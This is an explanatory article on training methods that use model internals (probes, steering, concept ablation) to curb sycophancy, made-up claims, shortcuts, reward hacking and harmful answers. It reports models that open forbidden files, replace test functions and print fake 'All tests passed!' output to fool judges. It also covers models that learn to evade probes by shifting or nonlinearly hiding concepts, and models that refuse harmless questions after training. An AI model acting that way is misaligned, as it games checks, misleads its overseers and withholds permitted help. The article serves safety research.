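A developer can also use this direction to screen training data. For each example, the developer measures how far its activations differ along *v* from those of the original model. A large difference suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait, even if a model judging only the text would accept it.

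A developer can also add *v* only during fine-tuning, which researchers call preventative steering. Suppose the model needs a value of 3 along *v* to fit a flattering example, and its own value is 1. If the developer adds the other 2, training doesn't need to change the weights to raise the value, and it returns to 1 when the steering stops. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, but uses an instruction instead of *v*.

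Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, takes the direction away instead. While the model trains, each activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1. The model can't use the concept to fit the training examples, so it has to fit them some other way. After training, the developer runs the model normally. In its developers' tests, the method greatly reduced emergent misalignment without any change to the training data.

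Such methods do not always work better, even though they act more directly. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, compared ways of making a model's answers express a chosen concept, and prompting and fine-tuning beat steering with sparse autoencoder features. But a developer can get a concept into an answer by asking for it. It is much harder to write an instruction that stops a model from learning an unwanted trait from hundreds of thousands of examples, and AxBench did not test that.

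### Probes that reward accuracy

Language models often make up facts, and checking a long answer usually requires a web search for each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make this checking practical for RL. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

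When a probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and RL makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. During training, these two probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the updated model's text.

The full system reduced made-up claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The system generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one.

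An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking the model while people use it, so the 10% is the fairer figure to compare with fine-tuning. Even the full system caught only 56% of the made-up claims, and it mishandled 42% of those it caught.

With 256 corrections to choose from, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own written grades. Gemma's activations apparently contained better information about the corrections than those grades did. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. That estimate does not show whether training on Gemini's grades would have produced a more accurate model.

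The side effects were small. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, apart from a 2-point drop on one test of general knowledge. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text incoherent. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the grading could miss errors that were also in the labels, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

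### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Goodfire's study of November 2026 includes a more direct comparison with methods that change the data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish the concepts a model expresses from those it relies on. For example, a program that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender.

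They tested this idea on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO. Afterward, it more often abandons its answer to a factual question when the user says the answer is wrong. Yet an AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the preference data, and more of it in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones. OLMo probably becomes more sycophantic because a large model wrote most of the preferred responses and a very small one wrote most of the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and DPO trains on the differences between their responses.

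Fel and colleagues left the data alone and added a penalty to the loss. Let *z* be the activations in one layer, *v* the direction for sycophancy, and *s* the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. The version that worked best calculates

ν = (∇*s* · *v*)(*z* · *v*)

and adds λν² to the DPO loss. The second factor is the strength of the sycophancy signal, and the first is how much the margin would change if that signal grew. If the strength is 2 and each extra unit raises the margin by 0.3, then ν is 0.6, so roughly 0.6 of the margin depends on sycophancy. Training can bring ν to zero without removing the concept, as long as the margin stops depending on it.

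With this penalty, the model gained nearly all the ability that DPO normally adds, while its sycophancy stayed at about its pre-DPO level. Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results. Filtering out 30,000 pairs, inoculation prompting and penalising sycophantic responses individually did little better than making smaller weight updates. Each reduced sycophancy only when the model also learned less of what DPO was supposed to teach.

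The penalty also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other formulas for measuring reliance failed on the same problem, so success depended on choosing the right formula, and a developer might choose wrong. Still, the result is strong evidence for using internals when the fault lies in the dataset as a whole and a filter has no individual bad examples to remove. The researchers needed examples of sycophancy to find its direction, so they had to know what to look for.

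### Shortcuts that the labels cannot rule out

The same study includes an image version of the CoinRun problem. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and in all 2,066 training pictures the land birds are on land and the water birds are on water. A model can therefore score equally well in training by looking at the bird or at the background. After ordinary training, an image model called DINOv2 was tested on every combination of bird and background, and its accuracy on the worst combination was 51.6%. Penalising reliance on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%.

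To find the direction for the background, they used 64 birds, each shown in front of both backgrounds. They didn't need to label the birds, but they did need to know that the background was the shortcut. Anyone who knows this can often collect more varied pictures instead. Varying the data in this way helped in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels greatly reduced the problem.

An experiment with chest X-rays required less prior knowledge. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers chose 1,152 training images in which the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They gave an AI agent 120 sparse autoencoder features and asked which ones marked something other than evidence of disease. The agent had no labels showing where the drains were, but it picked out features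 for tubes, as well as for electrode leads and the edges of the image.

Accuracy on the worst group of patients was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several penalties based on the agent's features matched or exceeded 56.0%. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the ranking of methods is uncertain. The result is still relevant to Shah and colleagues' worry that nobody can list everything that stays fixed during training, because an agent found a shortcut among the model's own features. But the agent could recognise that a tube is not a disease, and an unwanted aim in a language model may be harder to recognise from a feature's label.

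### Penalising cheating and harmful answers

Fel and colleagues also used RL to train Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A file held the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it. It could earn full marks honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. Under ordinary RL, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in all of them after ten updates.

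The researchers then changed the reward for each attempt to

*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*.

The score *s* compares the strongest sign of cheating in that attempt's activations with the signs in other attempts at the same puzzle. With this penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction did not have this effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file requires no probe, but it worked in only one of three training runs.

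The improvement carried over to chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened this file in 30% of puzzles, and the model trained with ordinary RL opened it in 99%. Models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original. None of them had trained on chess, though both tasks offered a similar way to cheat.

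The study also compares this approach with fine-tuning on harmful requests. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an older open model. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1. The third column shows results when an attacker supplies the start of a compliant reply. The last column gives the share of harmless questions that the model answered. The researchers had not used these questions to choose between versions.

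| Training | Harmfulness | With a compliant opening | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 91% |
| DPO on judged responses | 0.25 | 0.55 | 91% |
| Directly lowering a probe's score | 0.16 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewards from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% |

The frozen copy reduced harm far more than DPO, but the model then refused a third of these harmless questions. Some developers would reasonably prefer the DPO model. Neither method changed general ability much. Each result comes from a single training run.

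Another reason for caution is that the models in the study were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough, but that its use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding the right internal patterns. Thomas Fel expects larger models to have cleaner internal concepts, which would make the method easier to apply, but the study did not test this at frontier scale.

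### When the cheating is already visible

A short program can detect whether a model has opened a forbidden file. Fel and colleagues' baselines did not include a penalty based on such a program, so the puzzles don't show that a probe was necessary.

*Steering RL Training* makes a similar comparison in another setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. After ordinary RL, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of test problems, although it had almost never tried to before training. The researchers then compared ways of identifying the cheating. With each one, they either penalised the flagged answers or "screened" them by leaving them out of the weight update.

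An exact check ran each program against the real tests. Penalties based on this check kept cheating at about 0%, and screening based on it kept cheating at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that wrote better programs than a model trained without the loophole. A penalty based on a probe also kept cheating at 0% in all three runs, even though the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. Screening with the same probe failed in one run.

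Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the models' answers by reading them, did worse than the probe. It caught most of the cheating but flagged so much honest work that the models' programming suffered. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. The probe had no clear advantage over an exact check where one was available.

A follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), makes the probe's success look less reliable. It used ten runs per method instead of three and trained for longer. It also trained its standard probe on other datasets, whereas the earlier probe had learned from examples of this particular loophole. The model still ended up cheating in most runs that used simple penalties based on the new probe or an AI judge.

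The models avoided detection by the judge by writing reassuring explanations and code that printed "All tests passed!". Simulated detectors that made random mistakes worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit. A detector's accuracy before it is used in training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. Probes trained on this loophole did suppress the cheating, which again favours developers who already have examples of the failure.

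Probes can also be redundant. In a small arithmetic experiment, a planted bug let a model earn its reward by copying a wrong answer from the prompt. A probe detected the copying almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the prompt detected it perfectly and took almost no computation. When the grader began requiring written working, the model went back to honest arithmetic and did not learn to disguise the copying. The experiment used a tiny model and single runs, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models would learn subtler cheating.

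Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) claims that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time at scale. If independent tests confirm this, probes would be most useful on long tasks where no program can check the result and reading every step would take too long.

### Training against the detector

Mowshowitz and other critics think developers should not train a model against interpretability tools at all, because the model may learn to evade detection by the tools, which would then no longer be reliable for verification.

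The experiments show that this happens, and that how the score enters training matters a great deal. Suppose a model writes a cheating answer and the probe flags it. If the score only lowers the reward, the update makes that answer less likely. If the update can also act on the score directly, it can change the activations the answer produces so that the probe no longer flags it, even when the model writes the same words.

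In Fel and colleagues' number puzzles, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, after training that acted directly on its score. When the score affected only the reward, accuracy was still between 87% and 90%. In the experiment with harmful answers, after 400 updates of direct training, the probe usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones.

Using a probe's score only as a reward does not fully prevent a model from learning to evade the probe. Wong and colleagues found that ordinary penalties could shift models' activations away from what their probe detected. This shift came only after the models had learned kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. The two stages would have been hard to tell apart by examining only the finished model.

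One safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model being trained can raise its reward only by changing the text it writes. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained Gemma as on the original, which suggests that learning to correct claims was easier than evading the probes. In Goodfire's study, using a frozen copy also largely preserved the original probe's ability to detect harmful text. But a model can still find text that gets misleading scores. After longer training, some models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless to the reader. Neither study shows what much longer training would do.

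Another reply, as Amodei proposed, is to keep a different detector out of training and use it only for testing. Fel and colleagues offer some support for this. Even where direct training had ruined the original probe, a new linear probe detected cheating in the puzzles with 97–98% accuracy, because the signal had only moved to another direction.

However, they trained and tested the new probes on labelled examples, including the original model's attempts at the puzzles. The results show that the trained model still represents the difference between cheating and honest work when it reads those attempts. They don't show that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating that nobody has labelled, which is the problem a developer is more likely to face when verifying a commercial model's goals.

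The held-out detector may also need to be of a different kind. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a concept from a small network, finding its new direction each time. Eventually, linear probes could no longer detect the concept, but the network still used it, having learned to store it in combination with another feature. As a simplified example, suppose the unwanted concept *u* and a harmless feature *c* are each +1 or −1, equally often and independently. If the network stores the product *uc*, its average is zero whether *u* is +1 or −1, so a linear probe cannot detect *u*. A later layer that also has *c* can recover the concept, because *uc* × *c* = *u*. A nonlinear probe could detect this code almost perfectly.

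This finding matters for concept ablation too, which also removes a direction during training. Similar removal methods in the bird experiment reduced the original probe to chance accuracy, but a nonlinear probe could still identify the background. When a model has been trained against linear probes, a linear probe's failure to detect a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

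A third, more theoretical defence draws on human compassion. People can feel good because they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward seems to depend on internal beliefs as well as on what they see. Yet compassion doesn't usually fade as people get older and learn other ways to satisfy the reward. If this is right, some ways of linking internal states to reward may be stable. Even on this view, other ways would make AI more dangerous, and nobody yet has a theory for telling the two apart. The argument is a good reason not to rule out all such training, but not evidence that any current method is safe.

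Some of Goodfire's supporters think its intentional design avoids the problem by choosing which parts of each update to keep. Critics reply that nobody can interpret all the parts. Fel and colleagues' results fit both views. Every escape they found left a trace that a suitable detector could pick up, but they searched for concepts chosen in advance and do not claim to have found every way a model can escape.

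Developers therefore have to choose a method that suits the fault and decide which detectors to keep out of training. The table shows what each method needs, what researchers have used it to fix, and the scale of the evidence.

| Method | What it needs | What it has been shown to fix | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoned advice | Varied dilemmas with high-quality responses | Blackmail and similar failures in tests | Commercial Claude models |
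| Preventative steering with a persona vector | A description or examples of the trait | Part of the sycophancy learned during DPO | 7 billion parameters |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions for the unwanted concepts | Much of the emergent misalignment from narrow training | Open-weight models |
| Penalty on relying on a concept | A direction for the concept and a suitable formula | Sycophancy learned during DPO; shortcuts in image classifiers | Up to 32 billion parameters |
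| Probe rewards for accuracy | Checked claims and a frozen copy | 10% of made-up claims, or 58% with probes and corrections during use | 12 billion parameters |
| Cheating score subtracted from the reward | Examples of cheating and honest work | Opening forbidden files in two kinds of puzzle | 9 billion parameters |
| Harmfulness reward from a frozen copy | Examples of harmful and safe answers | Nearly all harmful answers, with many more refusals | 7 to 8 billion parameters |
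| Penalty from an exact check | A program that recognises the cheating | Replacing the tests in programming problems | 4 billion parameters |
| Inoculation prompting during RL | An instruction that permits the cheating | Some of the same cheating, with large differences between runs | 4 billion parameters |
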